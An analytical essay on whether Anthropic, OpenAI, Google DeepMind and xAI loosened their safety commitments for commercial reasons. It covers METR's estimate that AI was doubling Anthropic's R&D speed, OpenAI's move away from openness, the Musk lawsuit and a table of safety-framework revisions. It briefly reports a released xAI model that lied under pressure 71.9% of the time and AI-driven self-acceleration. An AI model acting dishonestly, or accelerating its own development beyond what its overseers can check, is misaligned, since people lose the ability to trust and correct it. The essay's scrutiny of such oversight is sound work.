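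The recruiting story could be tested too. Amodei could name a practice and the date when recruits began to mention it, and former hiring managers at rival companies could say whether they noticed. Evidence that rivals launched earlier because of Claude would count against Anthropic. Anthropic's defenders should want both kinds of evidence, since a few examples of imitation cannot show that the company's net effect is good.

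### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, the outside group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade.

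Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One evaluator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that evaluator's work.

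The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. METR divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

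The answer depends heavily on where the faster period begins. Anthropic published its own estimates on the same kind of scale in April 2026. In these estimates, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, 1.9 times the earlier rate. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than four times the earlier rate, though over a much shorter period. By November, METR had more data, including scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump with no lasting acceleration.

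METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR also found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is equally consistent with wanting to restrain the race and wanting to keep a commercial lead.

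Anthropic did not immediately comment when Chan and Huamani asked about the findings, but Amodei had already conceded the main point in his September essay. His first concern there was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, including at Anthropic, because AI was helping to build its successors. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

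Anthropic was less forthcoming in its earlier public account. In the August Risk Report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double. This matters because doubling is the level at which Anthropic's policy recognises dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.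 Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR read the private version and publish that criticism.

METR's finding does not show that Anthropic ignored its own call to slow down. The faster period covers about a year, and nearly all of it came before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He was also asking for industry-wide limits, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting evaluators. Fast internal progress would not break the promise that Gwern describes either, because that promise concerned the models Anthropic released. The finding is harder to reconcile with Amodei's warning that AI's role in building AI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all", since METR estimates that Anthropic was already getting most of its extra speed that way.

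Outsiders could learn more from a second measurement. If the training delay Anthropic announced in November marks a lasting change, the company's rate of improvement should fall. The margin of error could hide a delay of a few weeks, so METR would probably need to measure over many months.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. This split was the figure most relevant to the research argument, because a company that builds frontier models in order to make them safe should be able to show how much of its computing power goes to safety.

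### A test based on dated text

The dispute suggests that outsiders should start by comparing what a company published on a known date with what it later did. On that basis, Anthropic did not break an explicit public promise when it released Claude 3 Opus, so critics who accuse it of breaking its word need the private conversations to make their case. But it did abandon the cautious release practice it had described in 2023, without clearly telling the people who had taken that practice for a policy. Defenders who say that nothing changed have to explain the 2023 text.

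The same approach gives a different result for OpenAI, whose frontier models are consistent with its published strategy. Its Charter has said since 2018 that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The Charter's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI is a better place to look for drift, because the Charter roughly defines when the pledge applies.

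Private assurances should count for less than published text, but they are still evidence. They count for more when several people heard them separately and wrote them down before any dispute began. An investor or recruit relying on a private assurance can ask the company to put it in writing. A company that intends to keep the assurance loses little by agreeing, so a refusal suggests that it wants to remain free to change its plans.

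Ambiguity is also evidence when a company knows about it and benefits from it. Silence about an obscure misunderstanding means little, because no company can correct every rumour. But by 2024 Anthropic's employees were hearing directly that a major investor believed the company had a policy of restraint, and a reputation for restraint helped it raise money and recruit. Anthropic could have settled the matter with one dated sentence saying that it had never had such a policy or had dropped it. Its failure to do so is weak evidence about why it moved to the frontier, but it is a reason to rely only on what the company's later assurances actually commit it to do.

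## Whether the stated reasons were new

An outsider can also check a company's stated reasons against documents with known dates. If new evidence changed the leaders' minds, they should have acted within a reasonable time after it appeared. If they were rationalizing, they more likely acted when the company needed money or a rival caught up, and settled on a reason at about the same time, even if the facts behind it were old.

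This timing test requires four dates: when the evidence became available, when the leaders came to believe the reasons they now cite, when they changed course, and when the company raised money, launched products or faced new rivals. All are usually public except the date of belief, which tends to survive only in private messages and people's memories.

Old reasons are harder to interpret. Suppose executives have thought for years that secrecy is safer, but start keeping secrets only once secrecy protects their sales. They did not invent the reason, but it does not explain the timing. An outsider then has to find out what changed in the meantime. If the danger grew as the executives had expected, they were probably carrying out a plan. If only the market changed, they probably acted for commercial gain. Some delay is innocent, because large organisations take time to agree.

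### A plan to become less open

OpenAI once encouraged its researchers to publish and now keeps much of its work private. The founders' early emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, show what the founders believed and when. Outsiders usually lack that information.

The founders never intended to release everything. In June 2015, six months before the launch, Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The launch announcement mentioned neither idea and promised that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The copy posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says AI should be spread as broadly "as is possible safely",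 but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". The edit may be trivial, but it is a reason to keep copies of announcements as they were first published.

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis challenged the founders' enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI, telling Musk that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to a blog post that had made the argument in December. Internal Tech Emails has the exchange with his name unredacted.

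Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning. Sutskever considered a case in which AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

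OpenAI made this email public in March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give everything away. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's view that it was "totally OK to not share the science", but stopped just before the words about recruitment. OpenAI was competing with Google for a small number of scientists, and openness helped it hire them. Three days before the launch, Musk had written that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. This recruiting motive complicates the usual story, in which OpenAI began with an idealistic policy that business interests later corrupted.

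The founders were partly open about the plan. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a fact checker at Wired who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Without mentioning recruitment, Brockman wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for instance if a technology was dangerous.

In 2018 OpenAI removed a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities from the mission statement in its tax filing, and announced in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It had no product and no outside shareholders at the time, although its founders had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017. The safety argument was already more than two years old, so OpenAI did not invent it to protect revenue.

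The argument for secrecy was not new when the Charter made it. It had been available within a week of the launch, and the founders had accepted it within a month. They let people expect more openness than they intended while that helped them hire, and corrected the impression later. This fits neither a simple account of strategic updating nor one of mission drift, since the founders held the belief before both the public change and the commercial need. People who joined or donated because of the founding statement could still fairly complain that nobody had told them how long the openness was meant to last.

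### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released a small version but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company less than four weeks after GPT-2, and Microsoft invested that July. A company that had used safety as a pretext for secrecy would have had more reason to keep the model closed once it had investors, but OpenAI released it. In 2026 Altman said the worries about releasing GPT-2 had proved overblown but had led to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*. Iterative deployment means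 releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. GPT-2 is a fairly clear case of updating, though OpenAI gave up little by releasing the model because it was not selling it.

In 2020, OpenAI began to make money by keeping a model private. It published the size and design of GPT-3, its next model, but let people use it only through a paid service. It explained that the revenue would support its research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Both reasons were true, and this time both favored restricting access.

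When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. In the technical report, it cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. ChatGPT had become hugely popular four months earlier, Microsoft had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January, and Google was about to launch a rival chatbot.

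Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to share its research openly, because it made no sense to open-source AI as powerful as it expected to build. He had made much the same argument in January 2016, when he supported openness only as a temporary policy, though an outsider in 2023 would naturally have taken his remarks as a change of mind. He may have meant that the temporary policy had gone on too long, or he may have misremembered what OpenAI had planned from the start as something it learned later.

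OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy around GPT-4, safety and competition. The safety reason was seven years old, and Sutskever had said it would grow stronger as OpenAI got closer to its goal, as OpenAI plainly had. The competitive reason was new to OpenAI's public explanations and appeared just as rivals became a threat to its business. Sutskever ranked competition first, so commercial pressure is the better explanation for how much OpenAI withheld in 2023. He deserves credit for saying so, since a company inventing a safety excuse probably would not have had its chief scientist play it down.

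### When competition made OpenAI more open

Sutskever also predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. OpenAI instead moved toward open release. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download and run. Eleven days later, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, although not all his colleagues agreed. In March he announced plans for an open-weight model. OpenAI released two in August, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In October it added versions that developers can use to classify content under their own safety rules.

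OpenAI had relevant safety evidence by the time of the release. Its researchers had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the "High" level in the company's safety framework. But they reported this months after Altman had announced the plan, whereas a rival's success came just before the change of mind. The tests still mattered, because a bad result could have stopped the release, and in July OpenAI postponed it to run more of them.

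The episode shows that commercial pressure can push a company back towards its founding promises as well as away from them. Competition from DeepSeek probably did more to bring about OpenAI's decision than loyalty to the mission did, so not every step towards openness should count as loyalty. OpenAI also kept its strongest models closed.

### What the Musk lawsuit revealed about the restructuring

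OpenAI's stated reason for creating a company that could take investors' money was the cost of computing. The emails support this reason well. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive computing clusters, though worth having, "play a less important role". By OpenAI's account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need computing power costing billions of dollars a year. If so, they did change their minds about what the mission required, two years before the capped-profit company existed.

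Their budgets support the same conclusion. Over its whole history, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In private notes from 6 November 2017, quoted at length in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018 alone. He also wrote that more money would not make the team move faster at that point, so the founders were more worried about future costs than current ones.

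The same documents show another motive. In August 2017, while weighing a for-profit structure against a nonprofit one, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer read him this line in court in May 2026. Brockman said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He agreed that his stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it.

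The new belief about computing and the hope of wealth both date from 2017, so comparing their dates cannot show which was the motive. Brockman's ranking of his options is more informative. On 6 November he put a for-profit company with suitable controls first and a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second. If he had cared only about paying for computers, a well-funded nonprofit should have been just as good. He may have thought that such funding would never come, or that OpenAI needed shares to attract staff, but personal gain could also explain the order.

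In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Two months later Brockman wrote in the notes that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited both statements in January 2026 when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

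OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had left out the context. Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and in the note Brockman was explaining why they could not honestly accept, which they never did. Musk also knew that a for-profit company was under discussion. In a call that September he talked about moving to something "essentially philanthropic" as a B-corp or C-corp, and OpenAI notes that he registered a public benefit corporation the same month. The fuller text makes the passage look less like a plan to deceive. But Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

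Whatever Musk knew, the public knew much less. The Charter of April 2018 mentioned a need for "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest, but did not mention that the founders had spent months negotiating over a for-profit company. Outsiders learned of the new structure in March 2019, sixteen months after Brockman's note. As with openness, the leaders had changed their view privately well before they said so in public.

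At the trial, Musk's side argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Brockman pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which he saw as an extraordinary success for the mission.

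On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI violated its original nonprofit structure, as Goldman stressed in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

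The verdict should therefore not change an outsider's estimate of drift. Even a ruling on the merits would have covered only part of the question. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reported that the judge stopped Musk from testifying about AI catastrophe, which she considered outside the scope of the case.

The evidence was more useful than the verdict because it showed when people privately held certain beliefs. Both parties quoted what suited them, so the full documents are more informative than either side's extracts. Only companies that face a lawsuit have to hand over such material. Nobody has published comparable notes from the founders of Anthropic or DeepMind, but that isn't evidence about whether their motives were purer.

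### The word "safely" in the mission

OpenAI's tax filings also show when its stated mission changed. American nonprofits describe their mission on an annual return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the early ones, OpenAI wrote of helping the world build "safe AI technology". It added the word "safely" only in the 2022 return, which described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

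The change attracted attention because the return came out in November 2025, just after OpenAI had restructured. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts reproduced in the article show it in only two. The other earlier filings also mentioned safe AI, but in different words.

OpenAI said that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that the new wording served the same goal. This is partly convincing, because the shorter wording predates the restructuring. It is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI used it in March 2019 together with the clause about safe AGI. But a rephrasing from 2018 or 2019 does not explain why OpenAI kept the longer text on its tax returns through 2023 and dropped it for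 2024, when investors supplied $6.6 billion on condition that it restructure.

The same edit removed a phrase more closely related to the commercial change. OpenAI had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" on every return up to 2023, although this had not matched its business since it began taking investors' money in 2019. Deleting the phrase made the return more accurate, but the delay shows that such filings are a poor guide to when an organisation's goals changed.

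Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the edit, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. The timing is too ambiguous to establish that. He also objects that the boards will be harder to hold accountable for safety now that the mission doesn't mention it, and this holds whatever the motive was.

OpenAI later promised in *Our principles*, published just before the Musk trial, to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. Euronews found no mention in that document of the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Omitting the pledge does not withdraw it, but this was an early chance to keep the promise of transparency, and the document does not make clear whether the pledge still stands or, if not, why OpenAI changed its mind.

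### The timing of the new Responsible Scaling Policy

None of the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 of its RSP was new in February 2026. The company pointed to slow governments, ambiguous tests and security standards that no company could meet alone.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | RAND reports that the highest level of security for model weights is not yet possible | Evidence |
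| October 2024 | Anthropic revises the RSP but keeps the general pause commitment | Earlier revision |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order on AI | Evidence |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins to push for a rewrite | Belief |
| March 2025 | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion | Commercial |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adopts ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether the risk is high | Evidence |
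| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Commercial |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest up to $15 billion | Commercial |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI release competing models on the same day | Commercial |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | Commercial |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 | Change |

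Karnofsky called the disappointment about government action "pretty old news". He said that the rewrite was mainly about design flaws in the old policy, and he wished it had come much faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. He told Time, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That concern was hardly new either, since the first RSP already had an escape clause in case a rival acted recklessly.

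Karnofsky's admission makes him more credible, because someone inventing a reason for a change would prefer a new one. It also rules out the simplest account of how Anthropic learned, in which it discovered in early 2026 that governments would not act and promptly changed its policy, so the delay needs another explanation.

He explains that it took him a year to get the change through. If he began in February 2025, he was arguing for it before any Anthropic model had needed ASL-3 safeguards and a year before the $30 billion investment, so the argument was not devised for that deal. But he was one employee, and the resistance he met suggests that Anthropic as a whole had not made up its mind, so the company may have adopted his view long after he did. At OpenAI, by contrast, Sutskever put his view of openness to three co-founders at once, and Musk agreed in writing.

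Outsiders have only Karnofsky's word for when he started and what he proposed. Anthropic could strengthen his account by publishing a dated early draft. If he proposed dropping the general pause commitment in the spring of 2025, the idea came before the pressures of the following winter. If the proposal appeared only in later drafts, those pressures become a more likely cause. Anthropic published two smaller revisions of the RSP that spring, and both kept the commitment. Readers of those versions could not have known that the person working on the policy full-time wanted to remove it.

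Anthropic dropped the commitment twelve days after a huge investment, but this timing is only weak evidence of drift. Anthropic announced four large investments in the year before the rewrite, and more than half the days in that year fell within a month of one. If an updating company picked its date without regard to funding, it would land within a month of a deal about 55% of the time. Even if a drifting company always changed its policies within a month of a deal, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of drift at 64%, and the true figure should be lower, because a drifting company would not always change its policies around a deal. The investors had also committed their money while the old policy was still in force.

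The approach of the capability thresholds is more telling. Anthropic kept the pause commitment while it constrained the company little and dropped it when it looked likely to become a serious constraint. A drifting company would do this, but so would a sincere one that had come to think a pause would do harm, since it would see no urgency until a pause became a real possibility. The most useful missing information is when the colleagues who had resisted Karnofsky gave way and what persuaded them.

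## Whether the changes all run in the commercially convenient direction

One change can coincide with a funding round by chance, but it raises suspicion when a company repeatedly draws lessons that save it money. The direction test is to count how many changes in a whole series were commercially convenient.

It rests on a rule of probability. People who reason well cannot predict which way their next change of mind will go. If a company's leaders expect next year's evidence to make them less worried about a danger, they already have a reason to worry less today. As a formula:

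E[P(later)] = P(now)

The probability someone gives to a claim, for example that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, should equal the average of the probabilities they might give it after learning more, with likelier findings counting for more. If an observer can predict that the person's beliefs will keep moving the same way, either the earlier beliefs left something out or the later ones are biased.

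The simplest version of the test is to count how many changes go in each direction. Suppose a company changes its safety rules ten times and nine of the changes loosen them. If the changes were independent and each was equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of these have exactly nine loosenings and one has ten, so the chance of at least nine is 11 / 1,024, or about 1 in 93.

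### Why a one-sided record is not proof

An honest company's changes can run mostly in one direction, because the formula requires only that a belief stay the same on average. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance that their models are dangerous in some respect at 0.10. Nine times in ten, the next year's evidence is reassuring and they lower the figure to 0.05. One time in ten, something alarming happens and they raise it to 0.55. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10, so these leaders are unbiased even though they usually become less worried.

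If they held ten separate beliefs of this kind, at least nine would fall about 74% of the time. A company that has drifted and loosens its rules 95% of the time, whatever the evidence, would produce at least nine loosenings in ten changes about 91% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.91 / 0.74, or about 1.2, which is almost no evidence of drift. If the honest company were equally likely to loosen or tighten its rules with each change, the same record would give a ratio of about 85. The test is therefore reliable only if the observer has an accurate idea of what an honest record would look like.

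Rules also differ from beliefs because a company may deliberately make a rule strict at first and relax it as it learns. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It explained in its changelog that it had done so partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024, it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and preparation. An observer could have guessed that such a rule would loosen, and the company does nothing wrong if it tells readers from the start that the rule is provisional.

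Nor are the changes independent, since a single decision can alter dozens of sentences and companies watch their rivals.

But in the example, the rare rise of 0.45 is nine times as large as the usual fall of 0.05. A company that mostly relaxes its rules for good reasons should therefore tighten them sharply when the news is bad. A company that never did so, even after alarming evidence, could not use this defence.

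### The record from 2024 to 2026

A change is looser if it lets a company do something that it had previously ruled out, and stricter if it requires something that was previously optional. A revision is neutral overall if it does neither, or does both to a similar degree. The documents themselves supply most of the record, along with Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, who compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks line by line. Leaving aside version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which was looser overall, the main changes are these:

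| Company and date | Looser | Stricter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Closes the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power | | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; wider escape clause; interim measures allowed if safeguards are not ready | New threshold for automated AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert input | Looser |
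| Google, February 2025 | Drops its promise not to build AI for weapons | | Looser |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Neutral |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking manipulation as a severe risk; may adjust its requirements to rivals | Reports on safeguards | Looser |
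| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Vaguer threshold for automated research; may weigh its risks against competitors' | Strengthens some commitments | Looser |
| Anthropic, March to July 2026 | Weapons threshold harder to meet; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | More ways for staff to report breaches; outside review at the Trust's request; must disclose redactions | Neutral |
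| Meta, April 2026 | May release a "high" risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk | Many new commitments | Neutral |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weakens six commitments | Strengthens ten commitments | Stricter |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | | | Neutral |
| xAI, 2025 to 2026 | Outside testing becomes optional; drops a numerical limit on dishonesty | Strengthens some commitments | Looser |
| OpenAI, September to November 2026 | | Safety documentation before training continues; wider monitoring; limits on internet access | Stricter |

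Seven of the nine entries are looser overall and two are stricter. If a fair coin toss decided each entry's direction, the probability of at least seven looser entries would be 46/512, or about 1 in 11. That is suggestive, but a coder who called Anthropic's October 2024 revision neutral would count six looser entries out of eight, and the probability of at least six is about 1 in 7.

The October 2024 revision is hard to classify because some edits made the policy stricter in one way and looser in another. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required itself to argue in writing that a model was well below a threshold. This obliged the company to argue for safety but let it choose the evidence. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1, from April 2026, as mostly clarifications, but Zhu found that four commitments had weakened, one was new and none had become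 stronger.

### Edits made when a rule is about to apply

A loosening is more suspicious if it comes just before the old rule would have burdened the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

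Anthropic explained that, for chemical and biological weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was likelier than theft to make that possible. It reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so excluding them hardly changed the risk. This may be right, but Anthropic cited no new finding. Only seven months earlier, it had specified a different set of attackers for the standard to cover. Without the edit, Anthropic would have had to show, just before a launch, that it could stop its own most skilled employees.

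Anthropic's review of the policy's first year shows a milder version of the same problem. The company reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Avoiding hurried testing was a good reason for the change, but a company that relaxes the rules it has broken will look compliant however it behaves. In another case, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic began to monitor itself more closely by tracking such gaps.

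None of these edits changed the main promise, which Anthropic restated in version 2.2. They changed how often to test, whom to guard against and what to do in the meantime, and few people outside the field would have noticed.

### OpenAI's framework and a promise of computing power

OpenAI's April 2025 revision attracted more attention. Fortune reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two rules differ less than they appear to, because the old rating described the risk left after safeguards, while the new one describes what the model can do before them. OpenAI also moved manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service, where it restricts the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. This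 change loosened the framework more clearly, because terms of service bind customers and do not require OpenAI to hold back a model.

The clause on rivals was the most convenient change. OpenAI set four conditions for using it: the company must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. A coder could reasonably call this a narrow exception, but OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

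Zhu found other loosenings that OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the new text left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. Under a new footnote, smaller or modified versions of a model below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

OpenAI loosened its promise to Leike's superalignment team without changing the wording. The company had promised the team a fifth of its mid-2023 computing power, spread over four years, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month Leike resigned and complained that the team had been short of computing power.

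The promise was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by mid-2023. It had promised 20 of them over four years, an average of 5 a year. If the company grew until it used 400 units a year, those 5 would be just over 1% of the total. Growth made the promise easier to keep, so a lack of computing power is a poor excuse for falling short. OpenAI could fairly reply that more than three years remained and that it might have planned to provide most of the 20 units later, but it had closed the team that was the obvious one to receive them.

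### Weapons, vaguer thresholds and a missed limit

Google made its weapons promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. When Google removed the list in February 2025, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Competition had grown since 2018, but the money available for military AI had also grown.

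According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. They may all have concluded that the world had become more dangerous, but each also gained a potential customer. Anthropic at least kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, even when they cost it government business.

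Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision was less conspicuous. One threshold had concerned AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the years 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the example and compared progress only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Zhu codes this as a weakening because a reader can no longer tell what would count. Another coder might object that the example was never a limit. The change to safety cases, the company's written arguments that a model is safe, is more clearly a weakening. The company used to say it would update them through adversarial testing, and now says it may do so if it thinks this necessary. It also tightened its framework over the same period. The Future of Life Institute credits it with extending the framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models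 inside the company.

The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's August 2025 framework often replaced "would" with "may", and that a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards had become an option to share documents with them. The framework still set a clear numerical limit, allowing xAI to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that was dishonest 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. By June 2026 it had replaced the limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

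Gallagher, drawing on monitoring by the Midas Project, an advocacy group, also describes how a company can loosen a rule by reinterpreting it without changing the text. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards against misalignment that critics thought the rating required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability for which it had no robust test. Comparing versions of a policy would miss a case like this, so it may understate how far companies have loosened their rules. Because the Midas Project looks for violations, however, its monitoring will not show the occasions when a company did more than its rules required.

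Coders could also disagree about the documents companies wrote to comply with new laws. OpenAI (2026) published one in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the change looks neutral. Gallagher is harsher about Anthropic's equivalent because it is the document California can enforce, yet it does not attach binding safeguards to its risk levels.

### What counts as a change

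Zhu's study is the most systematic attempt to count such changes. It covers twelve revisions and traces each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one. A change counts if it affects what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

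The result looks different if it also includes the 173 commitments that companies added.

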